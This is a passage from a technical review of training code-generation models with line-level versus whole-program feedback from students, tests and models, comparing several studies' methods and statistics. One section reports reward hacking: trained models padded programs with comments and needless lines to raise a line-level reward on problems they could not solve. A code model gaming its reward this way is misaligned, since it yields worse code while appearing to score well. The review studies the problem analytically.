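Wong and Tan recruited ten students, from beginners to experts, based on their earlier coursework. For each of 17 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, they chose 15 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, excluding any that appear in the test benchmarks. Each model wrote its own programs for these problems, and the students marked the lines that contained errors.

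Wong and Tan don't make clear how many programs the students labelled. They mention ten samples per problem in one place and four in another, perhaps because they generated ten and showed the students four. With 15 problems per model, that would make 60 programs per model, or 150 if the students saw all ten. The first 19 questions were honeypots, and a "question" probably means a program, since each model had only 15 problems. If each model had its own honeypots, 41 programs, or 131, were left to train it.

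Four samples per problem from each of 17 models make 1,020 programs. A student would have needed 153 hours to judge them all at the nine minutes per program that Wen and colleagues measured, which is hard to believe for coursework. The students must have worked much faster or divided the programs among themselves. Wong and Tan do not report how long the judging took.

They then tuned each model on its fractional scores with PPO. Programs were limited to 128 tokens, which may have weakened the feedback, because a solution to a hard LeetCode problem can easily be longer. If the limit cut off a program whose lines were all correct so far, the program would fail but could still score 1.

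To measure the effect, Wong and Tan tested every model before and after tuning on HumanEval and on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of tasks for entry-level programmers. They report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If m of n samples for a problem pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples fail. With the 100 samples per problem used here, pass@1 is the proportion of programs that pass, and pass@100 is the proportion of problems solved at least once.

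| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-6B | 7.0 → 8.6 | 20.7 → 20.9 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 7.0 → 8.7 | 27.4 → 32.8 | 52.6 → 57.0 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 20.2 → 19.4 | 35.3 → 35.7 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 21.9 → 21.9 | 55.0 → 57.9 | 75.6 → 76.0 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 30.1 → 30.3 | 41.5 → 42.7 | 49.4 → 49.4 | 40.8 → 40.8 | 62.7 → 62.8 | 74.4 → 74.6 |
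| Average change, all 17 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The last row gives the averages that Wong and Tan report, in percentage points. Averaging their results for individual models gives slightly lower pass@100 figures of 1.1 on HumanEval and 0.5 on MBPP. On HumanEval pass@1, eight models improved, three got worse and six didn't change.

### How far to trust the gains

InCoder-6B accounts for more than half of the total gain in HumanEval pass@1, and without it the average gain falls from 0.17 points to 0.08. Wong and Tan point out that models like InCoder may need a hint about the programming language at the start of the prompt, and that their standard setup left such hints out. Training on Python programs may simply have taught the model to write Python when asked, and almost any reward that favoured sensible Python could have done the same.

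Wong and Tan grouped the models by size to check that the gains weren't random, but grouping can't establish that because each model has only one result after training. They report that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gained 0.1 points in HumanEval pass@1 on average. The individual results give that figure only if InCoder-6B is included. The seven models below 6 billion parameters lost 0.1 points on average.

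The gains also don't vary consistently with model size, although Wong and Tan suggest that larger models benefit more. On HumanEval, the gain in pass@10 rises from 0.12 points in the smallest group of models to 0.74 in the largest, but on MBPP it falls from about 1 point to 0.1.

Some of the variation is sampling error. For a model that passes 20% of the time, 100 samples on each of HumanEval's 164 problems give pass@1 a standard error of at most 0.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such measurements is at most 0.44. Most of the individual changes are no larger than that. For the average over 17 models, the standard error is at most about 0.09, so the gain of 0.17 is around two standard errors, and the 0.08 that remains without InCoder-6B is about one. These figures exclude random variation between training runs, which may well matter more. Measuring it would require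 repeated runs, and Wong and Tan report none.

The best evidence of a real effect is in HumanEval pass@100, where ten models improved and two got worse. Twelve coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. But this result is odd, because one would expect a correctness reward to make correct programs more frequent and so raise pass@1 first. After training, StarCoder2-3B solved 11 more problems at least once in 100 attempts, yet a smaller proportion of its programs passed. Its programs may just have become more varied.

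Even a large, repeatable gain wouldn't show that line labels caused it, because Wong and Tan didn't train any model on whole-output ratings from the same students, on test results, or on random scores. Their algorithm received one number per program, and a student's estimate of how much of the program was right might have worked just as well.

They also report no agreement figures, so a reader can't tell whether the students' labels were reliable. On a similar task in *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (2025), two annotators who inspected incorrect generated programs reached a κ of 0.85, which the paper attributes to the wrong line usually being obvious. Ten students of very mixed ability may have agreed less. Noisy labels, too few labels and a poor scoring rule would each produce small gains, and this experiment can't distinguish between them.

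Wong and Tan call the small amount of human feedback a significant limitation that may have reduced the improvement. They say that enough skilled annotators are hard to find, and suggest having language models judge the code instead. They still describe the improvements as significant across all model sizes, without a statistical test.

### A method from automatic grading

Wong and Tan trace the procedure for estimating annotators' reliability to two earlier papers, Ling and Tan's *Human-assisted computation for auto-grading* (2018) and their own 2024 conference paper, *Aligning crowd-sourced human feedback for code generation with Bayesian inference*. They took the 19 honeypot questions from the same work. The 2025 paper adds newer and larger models and sketches an alternative way to fit the weights.

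This background may help explain the fractional score. Partial credit is normal in grading, where a student who gets most lines right deserves most of the marks and the process ends once the mark is given. But a score that is fair to a student can be a poor target for a model to maximise, as with the padded version of `hcf`.

### Training on written explanations

People can also explain in words what is wrong with a program. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used such explanations to train CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, a Python model from 2022:

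1. The model wrote 30 programs for each of MBPP's 974 tasks. On 321 tasks, none of them passed.
2. For each of these tasks, a paid annotator looked at failing programs, picked one that seemed easy to correct, and wrote one to four sentences about what was wrong and how to fix it. The annotator then repaired the program with as few edits as possible.
3. Using 44 tasks, Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of the model, the refiner, to produce the repaired program from the failing one and its explanation.
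4. The refiner tried to repair programs for 128 other tasks, given the annotators' explanations but not their repairs. It found at least one passing version for 78 of them.
5. Chen and colleagues trained the original model on those 78 programs.

The researchers compared the result with several alternatives on 100 separate MBPP tasks. In one alternative, InstructGPT, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the time, replaced the annotators.

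| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's explanations and repairs (two examples in the prompt) | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refiner's repairs, guided by annotators' explanations | 36% | 68% |

A gain of 10 points is far larger than any gain Wong and Tan found in pass@1, but the two experiments are too different to show that explanations are better than line labels. Chen and colleagues trained on correct programs instead of scores, and they took their training and test tasks from the same collection.

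Training on the annotators' repairs alone gave seven of the ten points, so most of the benefit came from having corrected versions of the model's own programs. MBPP's solutions were also correct, but training on them lowered pass@1. Chen and colleagues suggest that these solutions were less like the model's own code, since more of them had high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model is to produce a text. Line labels also apply to the model's own programs, so they should share some of this advantage.

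The remaining three-point gap between the annotators' repairs and the refiner's is weak evidence that explanations work better than repairs, because there were only 100 test tasks and Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs. There is stronger evidence that the explanations carried usable information. When the untrained model tried to repair programs, it reached a pass@10 of 13.8% with the matching explanation in its prompt and 4.0% with explanations shuffled between tasks.

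The refiner's repairs passed less often when an explanation covered more bugs, and the average explanation covered 1.8 bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting the explanation into steps might help.

### What a sentence adds to a line label

One of Chen and colleagues' examples should add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list:

```
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
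    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The program adds up the three lowest numbers, whatever their sign. The annotator explained that it needs to ignore negative numbers and 0, and the repaired version adds a line at the top to remove them. No existing line changes, so under the repair convention the program gets a perfect score, as the base-conversion function did. The explanation does describe the missing step, in a dozen words. In a sample of 50 explanations, 10% dealt with a missing step.

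In another task, the program had to add a count to the end of each tuple (a fixed sequence of values) showing how many times it occurs, so that (6, 5, 8) becomes (6, 5, 8, 3) if it occurs three times. The model wrote `temp = (key, val)`, which puts the whole tuple inside a new one and gives ((6, 5, 8), 3). A line label can mark this line as wrong, but the line is valid Python and looks reasonable, so a learner still has to work out why it is wrong. The annotator explained that the code must unpack the key first. InstructGPT's feedback was that the program worked as intended.

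Explanations can also identify the inputs on which a program fails, which line labels don't measure. One annotator wrote that a function for counting the lists in a tuple works for several lists but not for a single one. For `hcf`, the sentence "save the old value of b before line 4 overwrites it" would give the bug's location, its cause and a repair.

Chen and colleagues' annotators took 27 minutes per sample on average and earned $23 for each, so the 195 samples that passed quality checks took about 88 hours and cost about $4,500. The annotators spent three times as long on each program as Wen and colleagues' students took to reach a verdict, although the 27 minutes covered both explaining the bug and repairing it. Chen and colleagues assume that explaining a bug is often less work than repairing it, but they didn't time the two separately.

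Once somebody has written a repair, line labels under the repair convention require no further annotation. A project that already pays for repairs therefore has little reason to pay people to mark lines as well. Marking lines by hand makes more sense when annotators can see which lines are wrong but would need much longer to write a working program.

### Human feedback on code since 2025

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest recent collection of written feedback, covering 81,642 language model responses to general requests, including 18,404 responses about coding. Coding annotators needed a relevant degree or software engineering experience. They wrote 2–10 sentences about each response as a whole, beginning with how helpful it was, and did not mark individual lines. Other annotators used this feedback to edit 3,548 of the coding responses.

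The edits to coding responses in *HelpSteer3* seem mostly to add material. They made the responses 782 characters longer on average, an increase of about a third, whereas edits to general responses added only 34 characters. The added material is probably comments, explanations and code for unusual cases, according to the paper. Labels on the existing lines would have left out much of what these annotators thought the responses needed.

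*HelpSteer3* trained one model to write feedback and another to edit responses using it. Together they raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests of many kinds, from 85.0 to 87.0. An editing model trained without feedback scored 84.5, while the comparable one with feedback scored 86.4. These scores have 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 points on either side and don't isolate coding, so they give only modest support for written feedback on programs.

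Other studies use people's judgements of code to train models that evaluate it. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025), which describes the same line-marking scheme as Al-Khalili and colleagues, used 210 hand-labelled programs to train a classifier of program types. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) trained two small models to write feedback on programs, using feedback written by students. After training, the models gave more accurate feedback than they had with a carefully designed prompt, even though some of the students' comments were wrong. This is mildly encouraging for projects that rely on students, as Wong and Tan's did.

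In recent work that trains with labels on lines or short stretches of code, the labels usually come from machines. *SemGuard* (2025) compares wrong programs with correct ones and asks a language model to pick the decisive line when several differ. *Text2Grad* (2025) has GPT-4o point out the code that causes an error, and *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives labels for edited lines from test runs. Wong and Tan's study seems to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that trained a code generator on people's line labels.

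### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to give several groups of annotators the same number of hours, train a copy of the same model on each group's feedback, and compare the copies. The table shows a possible design that uses the 178 hours and 20-line programs from the earlier budget and assumes that annotators take nine minutes to understand a program and ten seconds to mark a line.

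| Arm | Annotators provide | The model's reward | Programs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass or fail | The verdict | 1,190 |
| Graded rating | An estimate of how much of the program is right | The estimate | 1,190 |
| Line fraction | A label on every line | The fractional score | 870 |
| Line positions | The same labels as in the line fraction arm | A separate reward for each line | 870 |
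| Shuffled scores | Nothing new | Fractional scores reassigned to programs at random | 870 |
| Simple tests | Nothing | The result of two or three easy tests | No limit |

If the line fraction arm beats the verdict arm, the reason could be that its scores are graded, and the graded rating arm would test this. Comparing line positions with the line fraction shows whether it helps to tell the algorithm where the errors are, and requires no extra annotation. The shuffled arm measures how much the model changes through PPO alone, which would have helped in interpreting InCoder-6B's gain. People who label lines should also give a verdict, since this takes only seconds more and catches programs with missing code. The trainer could then score the same programs with and without the verdict.

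Two more arms would be worth adding if there is money. In one, annotators would mark only the first wrong line, and could cover almost as many programs as those who give verdicts. In the other, annotators would write explanations and repairs, and could cover about 400 programs at Chen and colleagues' pace.

PPO needs scores for programs that nobody has labelled, so each human-feedback arm needs its own reward model, trained on that arm's feedback and otherwise identical to the others. Researchers should assign annotators to arms at random, let all of them run the code, and include time spent on instructions and practice in the measured annotation time.

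The programs need thorough tests that neither the annotators nor the training algorithm can see. The main outcome should be pass@1 under these tests on new problems, and the researchers should commit to it in advance. They should also measure:

- the annotators' rates of missed errors and false flags, on a sample with carefully checked labels;
- how many needless lines the trained models add;
- how often new annotators approve wrong programs.

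Each arm also needs repeated training runs. If pass@1 has a standard deviation of one point across runs of the same arm, 16 runs per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the usual 5% level. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points, the size of Wong and Tan's average gain, would take about 390 runs per arm. Repeating the training on the same labels doesn't measure chance variation in the labels, so at least some of the runs should use feedback from different annotators.

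The problems should include both short and long programs, with separate results for each. An experiment using only tasks like those in HumanEval would leave out the long programs, for which the theory predicts that line labels work better.

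## Training experiments with line labels made by tests and models

Modern training uses far more programs than people could label line by line. Dai and colleagues therefore used a model and unit tests to label the lines of 838,000 programs that the model had written. Wen and colleagues' students took nine minutes per program, and at that rate people would have needed about 126,000 hours just to reach a verdict on each one.

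They also trained the same models on whole-program test results alone, a comparison that Wong and Tan's experiment lacks. Machine-made labels show how much a trainer can gain from line-level feedback when there is plenty of it, but not how well human labels would work.

### Finding the first wrong line

Dai and colleagues label a program in four steps:

1. Cut the program after its middle line and keep the beginning.
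2. Have the model write up to 20 new endings for this beginning, and run the unit tests on each resulting program.
3. If one of them passes every test, count the beginning as correct and make the next cut among the later lines. If all 20 fail, count it as wrong and make the next cut among the earlier lines.
4. Keep halving the remaining lines until the first wrong line is known. Label the lines before it +1, and that line and all later ones −1.

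This approximates the prefix convention. For `hcf`, the search cuts after line 3 and finds an ending that works, then cuts after lines 5 and 4 and finds none. It therefore identifies line 4 as the first wrong line, using three cuts instead of six. A 17-line program, about the average length in this data, needs at most five cuts and 100 endings, while checking every line could take 340 endings.

### From labels to rewards

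Dai and colleagues use these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the label of each line from the problem and the program so far. They took the programs from four stages of an ordinary PPO run, so that the reward model would be trained on the kinds of code it would later score. Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and label, so the ideal prediction is the average label. If 80% of similar partial programs were labelled correct, the ideal prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

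During PPO, a program with T lines then earns

R = R_tests + λ · (r₁ + … + r_T) / T

Here R_tests is the usual test reward of 1 or 0, and r_m is the reward model's prediction for line m. PPO receives this prediction, multiplied by λ/T, at the end of the line. The weight λ is 0.25 for a failing program and 0.025 for a passing one. Since predictions lie roughly between −1 and 1, the total reward is at most about 0.25 for a failing program and at least about 0.975 for a passing one. As in the test-gated score described earlier, the tests determine whether a program is good, and the line labels mainly help distinguish between failing programs.

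Dai and colleagues also initialize PPO's value function, which predicts the rewards still to come, with the reward model. This doesn't change the rewards, but it gives PPO a better initial estimate of where a program went wrong.

### What the line labels added

The two models were Qwen2.5-7B, which is public, and Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size. The table gives pass@1 in percent. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming problems, and this version has 612.

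| Training | Qwen: HumanEval | Qwen: MBPP | Qwen: LiveCodeBench | Doubao: HumanEval | Doubao: MBPP | Doubao: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Tests, value function started from the reward model | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Tests and line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| All three | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

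The full method beats test-only training in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.8 points. With ten samples per problem, sampling error in a LiveCodeBench difference is at most about 0.8 points, so the gains of 2.6 and 1.6 points there are probably not due to sampling error alone. But Dai and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

For Qwen on LiveCodeBench, the better value function alone provides 2.1 of the 2.6 points, so a trainer may get much of the benefit of line labels without using line rewards. But for Doubao-Lite on the same benchmark, the value function adds nothing by itself and the line rewards add 0.7 points.

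Models trained with line feedback did better than models trained without it on responses of more than 100 tokens, but the same or slightly worse on shorter ones. This fits the theory that a final verdict becomes less informative as programs get longer, although the two kinds of model may have written their long responses to different problems. Wong and Tan limited programs to 128 tokens, so they tested human line labels almost entirely in the range where Dai and colleagues found no benefit.

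The choice of programs mattered as much as the method. When Dai and colleagues trained Doubao-Lite's reward model on all the labelled programs, the final model scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, worse than the 28.2% it reached with tests alone. The 29.8% in the table comes from keeping only programs that failed but had at least one beginning the model could complete. Labels on passing programs add nothing to the test verdict, so leaving those programs out makes sense. But Dai and colleagues chose this filter by its LiveCodeBench score, so the reported gain for Doubao-Lite is probably a little too high. They reused the same filter for Qwen, so its larger gain is more reliable evidence.

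### How models exploited the line reward

Dai and colleagues added the division by T to stop a model from earning more reward simply by writing more lines that the reward model scored highly. Models could still earn reward by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code, so the researchers also changed the label of every comment to 0.

Useless code can still raise the reward when every label is correct. The six harmless assignments added to `hcf` earlier raise its average label from 0 to 0.5 and its reward by 0.125. Training does little to encourage padding on problems the model can solve, because a passing program gets a much higher reward. On problems it never solves, padding is an easy way to increase the reward. Dai and colleagues don't report how much needless code their trained models wrote.

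Jia and colleagues' theorem suggests that rewarding the change in success rate would be a better remedy. The process reward model predicts whether at least one of 20 endings works, which is close to predicting that rate, so a trainer could give a reward of r_m − r_{m−1} at the end of line m. Dai and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Labels depend on the model that writes the endings

If a beginning is sound and each ending the model writes for it passes the tests with probability s, the search labels the beginning correct with probability 1 − (1 − s)²⁰.

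| Chance that one ending passes | Chance that the beginning is labelled correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 0.6% | 11% |

The same line can be labeled correct when a strong model writes the endings and wrong when a weak one does. One mistaken failure also causes every later line to be labeled wrong.

Dai and colleagues print an example of such a mistake. The program has to find the shortest string of lower-case letters that doesn't occur in any password on a list. The search accepted the program up to the end of a helper function and rejected it one line later, at `def generate_strong_password():`. That function header can't make the program wrong, because the whole solution could still follow it. The problem was presumably so hard for the model that one of the endings it wrote from the earlier line happened to pass, and none of those it wrote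 from the header did.

The trained reward model gave this header +0.87. Its predictions turned negative two lines later, where the program checks only a single candidate. Training on many programs averages out accidental errors of this kind, which is a good reason to train a reward model instead of using raw labels, but it can't remove systematic errors. For example, about a quarter of the 838,000 programs came from problems for which the search found no correct beginning in any attempt, so even lines that only read the input were labelled as wrong.

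The method therefore works least well on problems the model rarely solves, which are also the problems where line labels should help most. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, pass@1 stayed below 3% under every training setup.

These labels depend on the model, which is partly an advantage, because the start of a program is of little use to a model that can't yet complete it. But they become outdated as the model improves, unlike human labels for the same lines.

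### Labels from deliberately changed lines

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label lines of code by altering reference solutions and testing the results. Their system, PRLCoder, has a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite one line or block of a reference solution, either to change what it does or to express the same thing differently. PRLCoder then compiles the program and runs the tests. It labels the rewritten part good if the program still passes and bad otherwise. It also labels all of the reference solution's original lines good.

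This method needs only one test run per change, but the label depends on whether the new line fits the rest of that solution. In the corrected `hcf`, changing `c = b` to `c = a` makes the function return 12 for 12 and 8, so the line would be labelled incorrect. Yet a programmer can complete the function correctly after `c = a`, as the version with the double assignment showed. In effect, the method tries one fixed ending, while Dai and colleagues try 20 new ones.

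The resulting programs also contain only one altered line or block, but most of the errors that Wang and colleagues studied involved several lines. Ye and colleagues report that the mistakes in their data overlap considerably with those of the model they trained, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters. They tested it on APPS+, an improved version of the APPS benchmark.

| Training | APPS+ pass@1 |
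|---|---|
| Supervised training on solutions | 30.0 |
| Basic whole-program reward | 30.8 |
| StepCoder, an earlier method based on compiler feedback | 36.1 |
| PPO with line labels | 35.2 |
| DPO with line labels | 36.7 |
| DPO with block labels | 38.8 |

The results in the table don't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that process supervision beats outcome supervision. With PPO, training on line labels gave a slightly lower score than StepCoder's, which Ye and colleagues copied from the StepCoder paper. The score was higher than StepCoder's only with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad examples without a separate reward model. Ye and colleagues didn't try DPO with pairs of whole programs, so the gain could come from the algorithm rather than the line labels.

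The paper attributes the weak PPO result partly to the reward model, which was right about 75% of the time, and to unimportant lines that made its predictions worse. Block labels beat line labels by 2.1 points under the same algorithm, which suggests that a single line is often too small a unit to label.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ye and colleagues trained a smaller reward model that recognised 84% of the good lines and 65% of the bad ones, in test data where 44% of lines were bad. If only 5% were bad, as in the earlier calculations, about five in six of the lines it flagged as bad would actually be good, and an annotator who is right 80% of the time would do no better.

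The 770-million-parameter code model in that version scored 18.7% at pass@1 on an extended MBPP, compared with 20.1% for a simple whole-program reward. At pass@80 it scored higher, 63.8% to 57.9%. The test set had only 100 problems, so both differences are uncertain. Wong and Tan's human labels also helped more with many attempts than with one.

### Labels from stack traces

BoostAPR, by Li and colleagues, trains a model to repair bugs in existing projects. The model first learns from patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed all the tests. It is then trained with PPO using two reward models, one that scores the whole patch and one that divides this score among the patch's edits.

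The second reward model works on edit spans, unbroken runs of added or deleted lines. If a patch passes all the tests, every span in it counts as good. If it fails, the procedure uses the stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the error occurred. Edits on the path to a failed check count as bad and the others as neutral. If the trace doesn't identify a clear failed check, edits in any function listed there get a lower score. If the patch can't be applied to the code, every span gets the same label. The three rules for failing patches produced 62%, 27% and 11% of their 9,248 labels, in that order.

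For a patch with total score s and span scores u₁, …, uₙ, span i receives

s · exp(uᵢ/0.5) / (exp(u₁/0.5) + … + exp(uₙ/0.5))

Two spans scored 1 and 0 get 88% and 12% of the total. The shares always add up to s, so a model can't raise its reward just by adding spans that look good. This avoids the padding problem that Dai and colleagues had to patch.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from Python projects on GitHub. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model fixed 17.8% of them. Training with whole-patch rewards raised this to 38.3%, and dividing the reward among spans raised it to 40.7%. On the Java bugs in Defects4J, which were unlike anything in the training data, dividing the reward added 5.6 points.

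Li and colleagues repeated the training three times and give a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points for the SWE-bench gain. In one run, the full method fixed 30 bugs that the comparison model missed, and missed 18 that the comparison model fixed. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, but the usual two-sided calculation gives about 0.08, so this result is weaker than reported. The gain still looks real, because it was similar with two smaller models (2.2 and 2.7 points) and when GRPO replaced PPO (2.3 points).

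The exact unit used to divide the reward seems to matter little. Dividing it by program statement gave 40.3%, which differs from the result for edit spans by no more than the variation between runs. Dividing it by larger regions of a patch gave 39.1%, and splitting it evenly over all tokens gave 37.6%.

### Checking the labels by hand

Li and colleagues had people check the labels on 150 spans from failing patches, 50 for each rule. People agreed with 82% of the labels from stack traces, 64% of those from the function-level rule and 94% of those for patches that couldn't be applied. Weighted by how often each rule was used, agreement was about 78%. These rates are imprecise because there were only 50 spans per rule, and the true figure for stack traces could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The audit left out passing patches, where an edit that contributed nothing is still labeled good.

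Better labels were associated with larger gains. Span rewards added 3.6 points on the 312 benchmark bugs that resembled training cases with strong stack traces, and 1.1 points on the other 188. The two groups may differ in other ways.

Li and colleagues also gave 80 carefully hand-labelled cases five times the normal weight when training the span model. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.7% to 42.1%, or seven more bugs fixed. This gain was more than half as large as the one that the 9,248 automatic labels had helped to produce. The hand labelling would have taken four hours if each label took three minutes, which is about as long as Nguyen Tung and colleagues' annotators needed to judge an explanation.

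This experiment is the most direct sign so far that a few human labels can improve a large automatic set, but the evidence is slight. Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a confidence interval for the 42.1%, and they call the test an upper-bound diagnostic. They also didn't give 80 automatic labels the same extra weight as the human ones, which would have shown whether human judgement made the difference. Repeating the experiment would take few resources.

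### Labels from repaired programs

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, labelled lines by the repair convention. A second model gets up to four attempts to repair each failing program with as few edits as possible, and the first repair that passes the tests determines the labels. A line is labelled wrong if the repair changes anything in it other than spaces and comments. When the repair only inserts code, Klassert labels the nearest line after the insertion as wrong, much as Pearson and colleagues did by hand for faults of omission.

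In a manual check of 100 samples, nearly 90% of the labels matched the location of the bug. Most of the mismatches involved insertions. The repairing model also sometimes renamed variables or restructured code unnecessarily, which caused correct lines to be labelled wrong. In Qwen3-Coder's repaired programs, 42% of the lines were labelled wrong, about ten lines per program. Many of these repairs were presumably closer to rewrites.

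Labeling lines by comparing them with the reference solution would be worse. Li and colleagues found that 41% of their model's correct patches shared fewer than half their tokens with the developer's patch, so this method would have marked many good lines as wrong.

Klassert's labels also depend on a model's ability to repair programs. About half of Qwen3-Coder's failing programs got no line labels because none of the four repairs passed. The thesis used the labels to train small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activations, so it doesn't show whether the labels would improve a code generator.

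### Machine errors and human errors

| Source of labels | Typical error | Manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Completions (Dai and colleagues) | Sound line marked wrong because the model can't finish the program | None reported |
| Changed lines (Ye and colleagues) | Workable line marked wrong because it doesn't fit the reference solution | None reported |
| Stack traces and heuristics (Li and colleagues) | Edit blamed because it lies on the path to the failure | About 78% agreement |
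| Repairs (Klassert) | Sound line marked wrong because the repair rewrote it | Nearly 90% agreement |
| People (Herbold and colleagues) | Slip, or dispute about which changes belong to the fix | 9% slips and 14% disputed lines in production code |

These figures suggest that automatic labels can compete with those of ordinary annotators at a tiny fraction of the cost. They can't show that machines are more accurate than people, because they come from different tasks and the machine labels were checked against human judgement.

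Human and automatic labels differ more in their kinds of error than in their error rates. If people make mistakes independently, additional annotators can outvote the one who is wrong. Repeating an automatic procedure tends to repeat its mistake, because a model that can't solve a problem will usually fail on the next 20 attempts to finish the code too.

### Do strong models still benefit?

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Within the range that Li and colleagues tested, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the benefit of adding span rewards to training with tests didn't shrink as models grew.

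Line labels could become more or less useful as models improve. A stronger model completes correct beginnings of programs more often, so its labels are more accurate. It also fails less often, which leaves fewer failing programs to label unless the trainer moves on to harder problems. Klassert's data suggest that stronger models' errors may be easier to locate. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model by OpenAI, passed the tests with 81% of the programs it completed, and Qwen3-Coder with 58%. Among the failing programs that were successfully repaired, 17% of GPT-OSS-20B's lines and 42% of Qwen3-Coder's had been wrong. But more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's failing programs were not successfully repaired, and these may have had the largest faults.

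The other uncertainty is whether the labels justify the computing time they take. Dai and colleagues may need 100 extra programs to label a single one, and they didn't test whether a trainer could do as well by using that computing time to generate more samples for test-only training. Stack traces take much less computing time because the test run already produces them.

### Where tests are weak or missing

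All four methods rely on tests, so weak tests cause errors in the line labels as well as in the pass/fail verdicts. The completion method makes this worse because it labels a beginning correct if even one of 20 endings passes. If a beginning can't be completed correctly but each ending has a 2% chance of passing the tests anyway, the method labels the beginning correct 33% of the time. Trying more endings would reduce the number of correct lines labeled wrong but increase the number of wrong lines labeled correct.

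Ye and colleagues found that some lines a model had deliberately broken still passed MBPP's three tests per task, so they had a model write more tests before collecting labels. Adding tests first is probably right for a project with human labelers too, because they might overlook the same faults as a weak test suite. Wen and colleagues' students, for example, tried only simple inputs. An hour spent writing a test for an unusual input improves the labels of every program written for that task.

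Human labels are more clearly useful where nobody can write a good test. Labelling code automatically from test results requires an agreed result to check. As Klassert notes, real projects often have incomplete tests and vague requirements, and passing tests doesn't make code readable or easy to maintain.

Human line labels could also help on problems that have good tests but are too hard for the model. Dai and colleagues had about 208,000 programs from problems where the model could not complete any beginning correctly, and training worked better without those programs. If annotators marked the first real error in even a few hundred of them, the trainer would know which early lines were sound and could measure how often the automatic labels were wrong.

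## Fine-grained and whole-output human feedback compared outside code

Researchers have compared detailed human feedback with single judgments of the whole output more thoroughly in mathematics, prose, translation and image generation than in programming. Detailed feedback usually did better, sometimes by very little, and in one study of image generation it did worse.

### Step labels in mathematics

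A written mathematics solution resembles code in that it consists of separate steps and one mistake can spoil the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 solve problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics questions, writing one step per line. People then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were misleading, or valid but unpromising. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

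In nearly all of this data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Their labels therefore give the same information as a verdict on the whole solution when the solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two kinds of feedback then take about the same amount of work, since a person who can't look up the answer has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

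These labellers had the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method. The same precaution would suit labelling code. Labellers also had to pass a 30-question test by matching the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and their later work included more test questions, which were hidden among the rest.

Most of the solutions the labellers saw were "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly even though their final answers were wrong, so it had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Lightman and colleagues collected these solutions in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

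The finished reward model picked one of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct, and its picks were right 78.2% of the time. Using the lowest step probability as the score gave almost the same result, 77.6%. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the model trained on step labels picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

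This comparison isn't controlled, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, while the step model had the ones selected to be hard to judge. Repeating the work with people would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of feedback:

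- the large model's step labels, up to the first error;
- the large model's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- an automatic check of the final answer.

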